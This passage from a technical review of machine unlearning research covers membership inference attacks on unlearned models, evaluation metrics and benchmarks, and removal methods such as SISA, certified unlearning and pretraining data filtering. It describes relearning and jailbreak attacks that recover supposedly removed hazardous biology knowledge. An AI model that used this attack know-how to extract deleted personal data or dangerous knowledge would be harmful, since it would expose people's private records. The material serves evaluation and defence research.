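The choice of images mattered more than the choice of attack, and testing only random images would miss most of the exposure. In a separate comparison averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of images unlearned with SCRUB when they were random images from one class, and 8.6% when they were highly memorised. RULI raised the rate for highly memorised images only to 11.8%.

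SCRUB and the gradient-ascent method left highly memorised images more exposed when unlearning them alongside ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a batch makes them too weak for the memorised images. When they grouped images by how strongly the model had memorised them, the attack's true-positive rate against SCRUB fell to 3%. This supports their explanation, but to group records this way, a company would need to know which ones its model had memorised, which can require training many models.

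The exact rates are uncertain because each attack used at most a few hundred unseen images, so a false-positive rate of 1% means only a few mistakes. If the false-positive rate were really 3%, a true-positive rate of 20% would imply an ε of at least 1.9, not 3. The privacy attack also takes its unseen images from models that had unlearned other data, not from retrained models. The definition allows each of these models to differ from a retrained one by ε, so the attack's bound on ε is only half as large. These corrections lower the bounds but don't remove the contrast between random and memorised images. Naderloui and colleagues also found that a classifier given only the images couldn't distinguish the two groups, scoring 52% on CIFAR-10, close to chance.

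Sparse fine-tuning did badly in the efficacy comparison, although it looks safest in the table. RULI distinguished its outputs from those of models trained without the image 81% of the time, compared with 67% for SCRUB. A likely reason is that sparse fine-tuning also damaged the model's performance on images it was supposed to retain. On the highly memorised ones, accuracy was 45% after sparse fine-tuning and 96% after retraining. The method may have protected forgotten records partly by making the model worse at remembering any unusual record, which helps privacy but doesn't remove the forgotten records' influence.

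Naderloui and colleagues also attacked two small language models after unlearning seven-token sequences. In the worst case, the attack identified 54% of the sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. They warn that training enough reference models for the attack may be impractical for the largest language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that less compute-intensive attacks, which don't adjust for each record, mostly can't distinguish an easy text that wasn't in the training data from a hard one that was. Withstanding one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a language model has forgotten anything.

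### Records that nobody asked to delete

Unlearning can also make the remaining records easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues tested a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and found that U-LiRA's confidence increased for nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. Many methods train further on the retain set, which may strengthen the model's memory of it.

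*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect even after full retraining. On CIFAR-10, a membership attack correctly flagged 80% of the retained images as training data before the forget set was removed, and 91% afterwards. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates alongside these figures, so the attack may simply have flagged more images overall, whether or not they were in the training data.

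Their main attack compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning. On one image dataset, it sorted forgotten, retained and unseen images with 95.6% accuracy, even though the developer had used SISA, an exact unlearning method. SISA had removed the deleted images' influence from the new model, but the attack could identify them because the old model had been trained on them and its outputs were different. A membership test can therefore show that unlearning failed only if it uses the unlearned model without the original. The attack is still a practical problem for a company whose users can save the old model's answers.

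### The NeurIPS competition

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, which gave nearly 1,200 teams a score based on the formal definition. The teams had to make an age classifier forget the facial photos of certain people, about 2% of its training images, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

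The organisers ran each entry 512 times and also trained 512 models without the forget set. For each forgotten photo, they tried many rules for separating the two groups of models by their confidence in the correct age group. They kept the rule that worked best and used its error rates to estimate ε for that photo. A photo earned points according to its ε, with the points halving for each additional 0.5. The final score was

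average points per photo × (retain accuracy ÷ retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ retrained model's test accuracy)

Simpler measures can give very different results. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar accuracy on the forget set had very different scores based on ε.

The organisers also made it hard for teams to tailor their entries to the test. The teams never had access to the photos or the retrained models, and they didn't know which attacks the organisers used. They could see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking used a new split of the data into forget and retain sets.

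After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with established methods, which they had tuned on the same score. Several entries did better, and the organisers concluded that there had been "substantial progress". The ranking of the leading methods stayed much the same when they varied how many models they trained and reused, and when they chose the attack rules on one set of models and tested them on another. But the version of the evaluation that needed the least compute, which the competition had used, scored the winning entry too low. That version started every unlearning run from the same original model.

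This is good evidence that leaderboards can produce more than gaming. The teams were optimising a score that was much closer to the definition of forgetting than accuracy or ROUGE, and they couldn't see the details they would have needed to exploit it. Still, the stable ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because the variants all measured the same thing. The order seemed to change under a simple membership attack, though the results were too noisy to be sure.

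Testing the methods on other data is more demanding, and the results were mixed. On a dataset of handwritten characters, some entries beat the established methods after light tuning, but the organisers couldn't find settings that worked well for the winner. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on five datasets and two kinds of network, tuning each extensively, and also found the winner less reliable in other settings. But the second-placed method, which resets weights chosen by their gradients and then retrains on the retain set, was consistently among the best and held up well against U-LiRA. The fifth-placed entry, which the organisers had been unable to reproduce, also did well against it. So at least some of the progress wasn't specific to the competition's data. However, Cadet and colleagues chose their forget sets at random, so their results don't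 show how these methods handle highly memorised records.

In the competition's results, some photos had an ε close to 6, about the highest the test could measure, under nearly all of the 12 methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared. The organisers had considered scoring each method by its worst photo, but many methods looked alike on that measure. The methods improved mostly by forgetting more people's photos, and some people would have gained almost nothing from nearly all of them.

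The score also used only one number from each model's output, its confidence in the correct age group. It didn't measure whether someone with the weights could recover the forgotten photos' influence by training the model further or examining its internal features. Head distillation, for example, came closest to retraining from scratch on a membership test but left every internal feature of the forgotten class in place.

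The computation required limits how widely anyone can use such a score. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking each deletion takes more computation than retraining. A developer could instead test a method thoroughly once and rely on it for later requests, but that would be safe only if the method works equally well on new forget sets. The exposed photos and the memorised CIFAR-10 images suggest that its performance depends heavily on which records those sets contain.

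## Which metrics and rankings hold up when they are tested themselves?

Metrics often give conflicting results for the same unlearned model. Researchers can check which ones to trust by testing them on models whose training they controlled, since they know the right result in advance.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics this way, using a small Llama model and TOFU's 10% split. They first tested for faithfulness, which means that a metric scores models that learned the facts higher than models that didn't. They trained 30 models of each kind. The first kind learned the facts from the usual answers, reworded answers or biographies of the invented authors. The second kind trained on the retain set alone, or on the retain set plus either wrong answers to the forget questions or celebrity biographies. This variety prevents a metric from succeeding just by detecting the format of the training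 data.

faithfulness = AUC(scores of models with the facts, scores of models without them)

Pairing each model that has the facts with each one that doesn't gives 900 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the model with the facts scores higher.

The second property is robustness. If a metric rates a model as unlearned, a small change to the model shouldn't reverse the result. Dorna and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, and separately trained the model on the forget set for one epoch. Let m be the score before rounding and m′ the score after it, with higher scores meaning more knowledge:

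Q = min(m ÷ m′, 1)

R = min(retrained model's rise after relearning ÷ unlearned model's rise after relearning, 1)

If rounding raises a score from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5. If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, R is 0.6. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. A metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust, but its poor faithfulness would pull down its overall score.

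The robustness tests used models from eight unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that didn't count as unlearned under the metric being tested. The table shows seven of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
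| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12 metrics tested, with a faithfulness score of 0.95, but it did badly after relearning. Most of the membership scores were also faithful, but rounding often changed them. Forget quality wasn't tested, and the truth ratio's score doesn't show that forget quality is faithful too.

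### Extraction strength

Extraction strength measures how much of the right answer someone has to give the model before it completes the rest word for word:

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest. For a 20-token answer, extraction strength is 0.75 if the model needs the first 5 tokens and 0.10 if it needs the first 18. Exact memorisation is similar, but it measures the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one.

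Extraction strength gives the model a text's opening tokens as a hint, so it can detect text that the model no longer produces unprompted. But it detects only the exact wording, so a model that still states the fact in other words can score close to zero. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already picked the same metric, extraction strength, using a different test in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They compared each metric's scores before and after four kinds of attack, including relearning and jailbreak prompts, and found that the two sets of scores were most closely correlated overall for extraction strength. They concede that when a score changes under attack, it is hard to tell whether the metric or the unlearning method is at fault.

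The same problem affects OpenUnlearning's robustness score. If a method only hides a fact, relearning will raise any metric computed from the model's output, even one that measured the output correctly. Each metric is also tested on a different group of models, because its own threshold determines which ones count as unlearned.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, raise another objection. Rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the formula for Q treats any fall as perfect stability. They replaced it with a formula that penalises changes in both directions:

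Q = 1 − |m′ − m| ÷ (|m′| + |m|)

They changed R in the same way and tested 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models. Extraction strength again ranked first among the metrics that use only the model's output and no retrained model, with an overall score of 0.875. The truth ratio still had a very high faithfulness score, 0.947, but its overall score fell to 0.542.

The result for membership scores is less stable. The loss-based attack's robustness to rounding was 0.48 in the first test and 0.935 in the second. The new formula penalizes rising scores less, but it could raise an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65. The rest of the increase must come from differences in the models or in how the two teams calculated the scores. Membership scores may therefore be fragile mainly on certain models. Dorna and colleagues deliberately chose to round models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding does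 the most to undo unlearning.

Lee, Kim and Jo's own unlearning depth score did best in the second test, with 0.951. To compute it, they run the original model on a forget question but replace its activations at one layer with the unlearned model's. They measure how far this lowers the log-probability of the answer's key words, then divide by the drop they get with the retrained model's activations. If the two drops are 0.5 and 2.0, the unlearned model has erased a quarter of what that layer held. The final score averages these ratios across layers and questions. It needs a retrained model, and it caps each ratio at 1, so a badly damaged model can look perfectly unlearned.

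Both tests used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and facts added by fine-tuning, so the best metric may differ in other settings. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 metrics on models that handle images and text. BLEU, which counts overlapping words much as ROUGE does, was the most reliable overall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind forget quality was the most faithful, but less robust. Extraction strength isn't among the metrics their framework lists, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results. But word overlap did fairly badly on text-only models, so anyone choosing a metric for a new kind of model would have to test it again.

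### The choice of score decides the winner

Even with well-tested metrics, someone has to decide how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU using three scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- **Forgetting** combines extraction strength, exact memorisation, the truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer. Each is subtracted from 1, so a higher score means less knowledge.
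- **Privacy** measures how close the model's results on four membership tests are to the retrained model's.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

The next table gives the harmonic mean with and without privacy. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to say that it doesn't know, and UNDIAL trains it to copy its own predictions after lowering the probability of the words it should forget.

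| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
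| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The same models rank differently depending on whether the score includes privacy. With privacy included, SimNPO scores 0.53 and NPO scores 0.15. Without it, SimNPO scores 0.49 and NPO scores 0.69, and gradient difference moves from last place to first.

The ranking that leaves out privacy is flawed because it places six of the eight methods above the retrained model, which never saw the forget set (last row). This placement uses a score of 0.47 for the retrained model, calculated from its forgetting and utility scores. The published table instead repeats 0.58.

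The retrained model's forgetting score is 0.31 because it can still guess some answers. Gradient difference scores 0.97, so it must assign the right answers far lower probability than the retrained model does. It therefore fails to remove the data's influence, since these unusually low probabilities reveal which data someone asked to delete. This matters less if the goal is only to remove a dangerous fact, but the score can't show that the fact is gone.

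Including privacy mostly fixes this, though a method still gets a better forgetting score for going past 0.31. RMU benefits from that scoring flaw, and it trails SimNPO by only 0.01, so the order of the top two means little.

### How tuning shapes a ranking

NPO's low privacy score may be due more to how Dorna and colleagues selected the model than to NPO itself. They allowed 27 tuning trials per method, though the grids they list contain 20 to 27 combinations of settings. From these they chose the model with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. This rule favours settings that forget as much as possible, even more than the retrained model does, and the final ranking then penalises the excess. A gentler version of NPO might have scored much better on privacy, but they would not have chosen it under this rule.

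Leaving privacy out of the selection was reasonable because the privacy scores, like forget quality and MUSE's privacy leakage, need a retrained model. A developer who had one wouldn't need to unlearn anything. Membership tests also need unseen data that closely resembles the forget set, which developers rarely have. So the metrics that best detect overshooting are unavailable during tuning.

Dorna and colleagues think it is fair to tune on the forget set itself, because that is the data the developer wants to erase. This makes sense for a deletion request, where nobody needs the method to work on other records. But the same forgetting score is used to select the models and also counts towards their final rank, so it can't serve as an independent check. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed rule for which metrics to use for selection and which to keep for the final comparison.

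Wang and colleagues try to make methods comparable after tuning. They mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They use the largest α that preserves most of the original model's extraction strength on the retain set, then compare extraction strength on the forget set. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, the original model scored 0.83. Gradient difference lowered this to 0.10, KL Min to 0.28, NPO to 0.37 and RMU only to 0.75. So two older variants of gradient ascent beat NPO, and RMU came last of six methods, although it ranked second in OpenUnlearning. But with the smaller Phi-1.5 model, NPO did better than both variants. This comparison also has no retrained model and treats lower scores as better, so it can reward overshooting too.

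### GEMMU

GEMMU, a benchmark Chew and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew from pretraining. Each method trains on one set of images and questions about a concept, and the final test uses other images and reworded questions about it. The researchers tuned each method separately, using only the training examples to find the best settings.

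They ranked nine methods by average score on the retained concepts minus average score on the forgotten ones. The table gives the ranks on two models, along with multiple-choice accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B. MANU prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers.

| Method | Rank, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rank, Qwen3-VL-8B | Forgotten, with image | Forgotten, text only | Retained, with image |
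|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Gradient difference | 1 | 2 | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% |
| SCRUB | 4 | 1 | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% |
| "I don't know" answers | 2 | 3 | 65.2% | 86.4% | 53.8% |
| RMU | 5 | 4 | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| MANU | 6 | 5 | 49.7% | 35.6% | 76.3% |
| LLMU | 7 | 6 | 86.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| KL Min | 3 | 7 | 88.8% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 8 | 67.8% | 66.0% | 64.8% |
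| NPO | 9 | 9 | 68.6% | 66.2% | 65.4% |

MANU had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, came first and second, while MANU came sixth and fifth. Held-out questions and separate tuning probably contributed to the change. But the benchmarks also differ in that GEMMU uses knowledge from pretraining and MLLMU-Bench uses invented people added by fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

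RMU's results show why it helps to test unlearning both with and without images. After unlearning with RMU, Qwen answered only 2.5% of questions correctly when a picture showed the forgotten person or thing, but 83.9% when the question gave the name instead. The model had kept almost all the facts but could no longer connect them to the picture.

The ranking still has some of the weaknesses that GEMMU was meant to remove. KL Min came third on LLaVA but hardly changed Qwen. Its best learning rate on LLaVA was 0.00005, but the search on Qwen went no higher than 0.00002, the value it selected. KL Min's seventh place may therefore reflect the limits of the search. On Qwen, the search selected the highest learning rate tried for six of the eight methods that have one, so wider searches might change other ranks too.

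The formula also rewards things other than forgetting. The example questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet RMU and SCRUB gain from scoring around 3%. On LLaVA, training with "I don't know" answers raised fill-in-the-blank accuracy about pictures of the retained concepts from 40% to 88%, presumably because the model practised that type of question. This improvement raised the method's rank. GEMMU has no retrained model for comparison, so there is no way to tell how far either score should move.

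### Forget quality and the choice of reference answers

Even with a retrained model for comparison, the researcher still has to decide what to compare. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that forget quality depends heavily on which version of the right answer is used to calculate the truth ratio. The paper reports forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is a perfect score.

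Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 1% split. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced some forgotten answers word for word, including one about a florist and a game developer. When they replaced TOFU's reworded answers with the original ones, the score dropped to −31.05.

The improvement was misleading, but the example is less damning than it looks because the model still clearly failed the test with the reworded answers. Its score of −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the usual 5% threshold. The score of −31.05 is also hard to explain. With 40 questions per model, the smallest p-value the test can produce is about 2 × 10⁻²³, a score of about −22.7, so −31.05 can't come from one truth ratio per question.

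Their alternative, FADE ("functional alignment for distributional equivalence"), doesn't use fixed answers. Both models write 100 answers to each question, and each model then rates how likely it finds the answers:

FADE = average of log(P_retrained ÷ P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned ÷ P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

A score of zero means the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities. Because retraining results vary by chance, Cho and colleagues also calculated FADE between models retrained with different random seeds, and used the result as a realistic target.

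None of the five methods tested on TOFU came near that target, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from it as unlearning went on. When asked for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, three retrained models, which had to guess, gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities between 15% and 41%. The NPO model gave that answer a probability of about one in ten trillion and mostly generated rambling text about hairdressers or electricians.

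The results for image generators were similar. According to a classifier, a method called ESD stopped a model from producing recognisable Van Gogh images in 100% of cases. But the model's FADE score rose from 108 before unlearning to 209 afterwards, compared with 1.9 between two retrained models. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced images in some other style, while the unlearned model produced images with hardly any style.

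FADE is well suited to detecting overshooting, and it matches the definition of influence removal more closely than forget quality does. But a high score isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that has lost the facts and writes gibberish also scores high. And since FADE compares only outputs, a model with hidden knowledge could still score low.

The claim that no method reaches the target also rests on limited tuning. Cho and colleagues ran all five language-model methods at the same learning rate for the same number of passes, a practice the GEMMU paper criticises. Better settings could easily have narrowed the large gaps, though they might not have closed them.

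### Checking the experiment before reading the score

All these comparisons assume that the original model learned the forget set and that the code measures what it should. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, propose three checks to make before reading any unlearning score:

1. **Memorisation and leakage.** The original model must answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions than the retrained model does, while their accuracy on the retain set stays within 3 points. No forget question may also appear in the retain set.
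2. **Scoring.** The scoring rule must give right answers clearly higher marks than wrong ones.
3. **Code.** The training program must do what the researchers intended.

Each check found a real problem. MMBench, a popular test for models that handle images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set too. One lenient scoring rule gave a model 0.87 when set to match the correct letter and 0.84 when set to match a wrong one. Two coding mistakes removed nearly all memorisation of the forget set, yet both training runs finished without an error message.

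MLLMU-Bench failed the first check, with a gap of 12.7 points, though Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it would have passed with a threshold of 12 points. The more serious problem is that their original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly, which leaves little room to tell unlearning methods apart. Other training settings could produce better memorisation, so this isn't a reason to reject every result on that benchmark.

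They then made 234 unlearned models, using six methods, three learning rates and three base models, and measured each one's distance from a retrained model:

D = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

The retrained models still answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions, so a method that scores much lower has overshot. At the lowest learning rate, ranking the methods from lowest to highest forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by D. At the highest rate on MMBench with LLaVA, the two orders were exact opposites. Random labelling had the lowest forget accuracy at every rate, and at the highest rate it was also furthest from the retrained model.

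Of the 234 models, 170 kept a retain accuracy of at least 70%. Of these, 132 (78%) were closer than the original model to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 (94%) were further from it in internal activations. The second figure needs a control, because Khan and colleagues retrained only one model per setting. Two retrained models might also differ considerably in their activations, as Yong and colleagues found for image classifiers, and any further training could move a model away from a particular retrained model.

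Their recovery test does have a control, the retrained model. LLaVA had at first mostly memorised questions with their options in a fixed order, so they trained it again with the options shuffled to make it learn the content. They then counted how many of the forget questions that a model got wrong in the original order it got right in all the other orders they tried. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, unlearned models recovered 25% and the retrained model 6%. On MMBench there was no clear difference, at 9% and 7%. The ScienceQA result comes from one base model and one random seed, but it is good evidence that the unlearned models retained some answers after their ordinary accuracy score had dropped.

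## Has any method been shown to remove the information?

A convincing claim of removal must meet three conditions. The unlearned model should match one retrained without the information in more than its ordinary outputs. The information should come from pretraining, because facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove. People who didn't design the method should also have tested it, since designers can easily overlook the attack that would break it.

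No method for editing a finished language model clearly meets this standard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers research up to mid-2026, concludes that none of the gradient-based families of methods it reviews produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. The better-supported claims are for approaches that control what enters the weights during training, which require the developer to plan ahead or repeat much of the training.

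### Retraining only part of the model

Full retraining removes a record's influence by construction, provided that the developer actually left the record out. SISA, proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), keeps this guarantee with less work by training a separate model on each shard of the data. It saves further work by splitting each shard into slices. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves a copy of its weights before adding each slice. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that record's slice was added and retrains from there without it. All the models vote on the answer for each input.

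The models never exchange updates, so the deleted record can't have affected the others. If the developer handles K deletion requests in one batch, the expected number of records to retrain on, ignoring the savings from slices, is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K

where N is the size of the dataset and S is the number of shards. With a million records and 20 shards, a single deletion means retraining on about 50,000 records, a twentieth of the full cost. Slices can lower this by up to a third on average. But ten deletions will usually fall in several different shards, which raises the figure to about 401,000. With 60 deletions it is about 954,000, and sharding saves almost nothing.

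More shards would help, but each model would have less data to learn from. With more than 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost over five percentage points of accuracy even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had the right label among its top five guesses 92.9% of the time. SISA scored about 16 points lower on average, or 12 points lower when the researchers averaged the models' predictions instead of counting votes.

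This would probably do serious harm to a language model, which depends on a single network learning from an enormous range of text. A version with 20 shards would also have to run 20 models for every answer. Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models because of its special training process and storage needs. Qiu and colleagues describe less demanding variants that add small trainable components to a pretrained model and apply SISA only to those. These variants can delete fine-tuning data but not pretraining data. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, a 2026 paper, uses convolutional networks, a much smaller kind of model.

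SISA's claim depends on its procedure, so an outside tester would mainly need to check that the developer followed it. The claim is only that SISA removes the influence of the deleted data, not the knowledge in that data.

### Proving that little influence remains

Certified unlearning allows a small amount of influence to remain, with a proven limit expressed in the same ε and δ that define influence removal. Bourtoule and colleagues fairly object that the remaining influence isn't zero, but most people asking for a deletion would probably accept a small remainder.

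The difficulty is proving the limit for a large network. Certified removal began with linear classifiers, according to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026). The early method estimates how the weights would change without the record, moves them there in one step, and adds enough random noise to hide the remaining error. To know how much noise is enough, the developer needs a bound on that error, which usually depends on two assumptions about the loss:

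- **Strong convexity** means that the loss forms a single bowl, with one lowest point. Removing a record then moves that point only slightly. A deep network's loss has many low points, and without the record, training might have ended at a different one.
- **Smoothness** means that the slope of the loss can't change too abruptly. Many methods also need to know the exact limit on that change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network.

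*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether such assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that methods relying on convexity scale poorly to deep networks because the assumption is false there.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid both assumptions. They treat the weights as one long vector and shrink it, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀. They then train on the retain set with the update

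new weights = weights − γ × (clipped gradient + λ × weights) + random noise

where γ is the learning rate, λ pulls the weights towards zero, and clipping limits the length of the gradient. After the shrinking step, a model that trained on the forget set and one that didn't can be at most 2C₀ apart. The retain set adds nothing about the deleted records, and each round of noise hides more of the original difference. The proof compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps.

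The noise also greatly reduces the model's accuracy, which the developer has to restore with ordinary training on the retain set. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero. With ε at 1 and a tenth of the images deleted, getting back to 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30.

That network had only about 20,000 weights. The researchers also tried a larger one whose lower layers came from public data and didn't need unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the larger network reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

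Larger models make the problem worse because the method adds noise to every weight. If the amount of noise per weight is fixed, the length of the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would be about 590 times as long as for the small CIFAR-10 network. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes very large models a challenge. Their guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of attack, but their experiments are far from removing pretraining data from a language model.

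### Leaving the data out before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can filter it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter first searched every document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The rest could go to a small classifier, which judged whether they really concerned the forbidden topic. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the main pretraining stage, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

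O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in the test. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some apparent recoveries in other studies may therefore come from a model relearning shortcuts like this one. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

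The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles is an even more informative test for hidden knowledge, because the articles contain almost none of the missing facts. This training quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

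Filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no set of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage in the prompt. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour such as toxic language, which doesn't depend on rare facts.

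The researchers admit that ten thousand training steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They suspect that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time. But an attacker who trains the model on such text is teaching it something new, which no form of removal can prevent.

This is strong evidence that a model can lack a body of pretraining knowledge and stay useful, though the people who built the filter also ran the attacks. The filtered model is a kind of retrained model, so the main uncertainty is what the filter missed. Filtering can't satisfy a deletion request that arrives after training, but it could improve research on unlearning. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, but O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models of the same design. Other researchers can apply unlearning methods to the unfiltered model and compare the result with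 the filtered one, which was never trained on most of the material.

### Giving each source its own neurons

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let the developer decide after training what to forget. They divide the neurons in part of each layer into a shared group, which is active for every document, and a pool. Each source of data, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own random selection from the pool. Their main model had 500 shared neurons per layer and a pool of 8,000. Each of about 6 million articles used 100 neurons from the pool.

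If a fact appears in only one article, that article's own neurons tend to learn it first, because training on other articles keeps disrupting the shared neurons. This leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles repeat collect in the shared neurons. To forget an article, the developer stops using its neurons. Unlike SISA, this method lets one network learn from all the data, and that network did about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks.

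The researchers trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch and compared it with a model retrained without the target articles. With an article's neurons switched off, the model lost the facts that the retrained model lacked but kept those that the retrained model could infer or had learned elsewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, damaged related facts from other articles about as quickly as the target facts.

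They trained another model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. After switching off that source, they fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on another part. The loss fell at about the same rate as in a model trained without the books, whereas an ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered within 10 fine-tuning steps. Searches for prompts that would extract the text also did about as well on the switched-off model as on the one trained without the books.

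These are the right comparisons, on information learned in pretraining, and the results are impressive. But the experiments only switched the neurons off, which left the information in the weights. Because a source's name determines which neurons that source uses, someone with the full model and the selection code could presumably switch them back on.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting the relevant weights to zero for permanent removal. This could become destructive because the articles share neurons. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so permanently deleting 100 articles would zero out about 72% of it (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰), and the model would probably lose much of what it had learned from other articles. Testing repeated permanent deletion would be more informative than another test with the switch off.

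The developer must also define the sources before training. If each source is an article, a request to forget a person who appears in thousands of articles doesn't match any one source. Ghosal and colleagues list such requests as an open problem, along with larger models and the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They designed the method and ran the tests themselves.

### Copying the outputs into new weights

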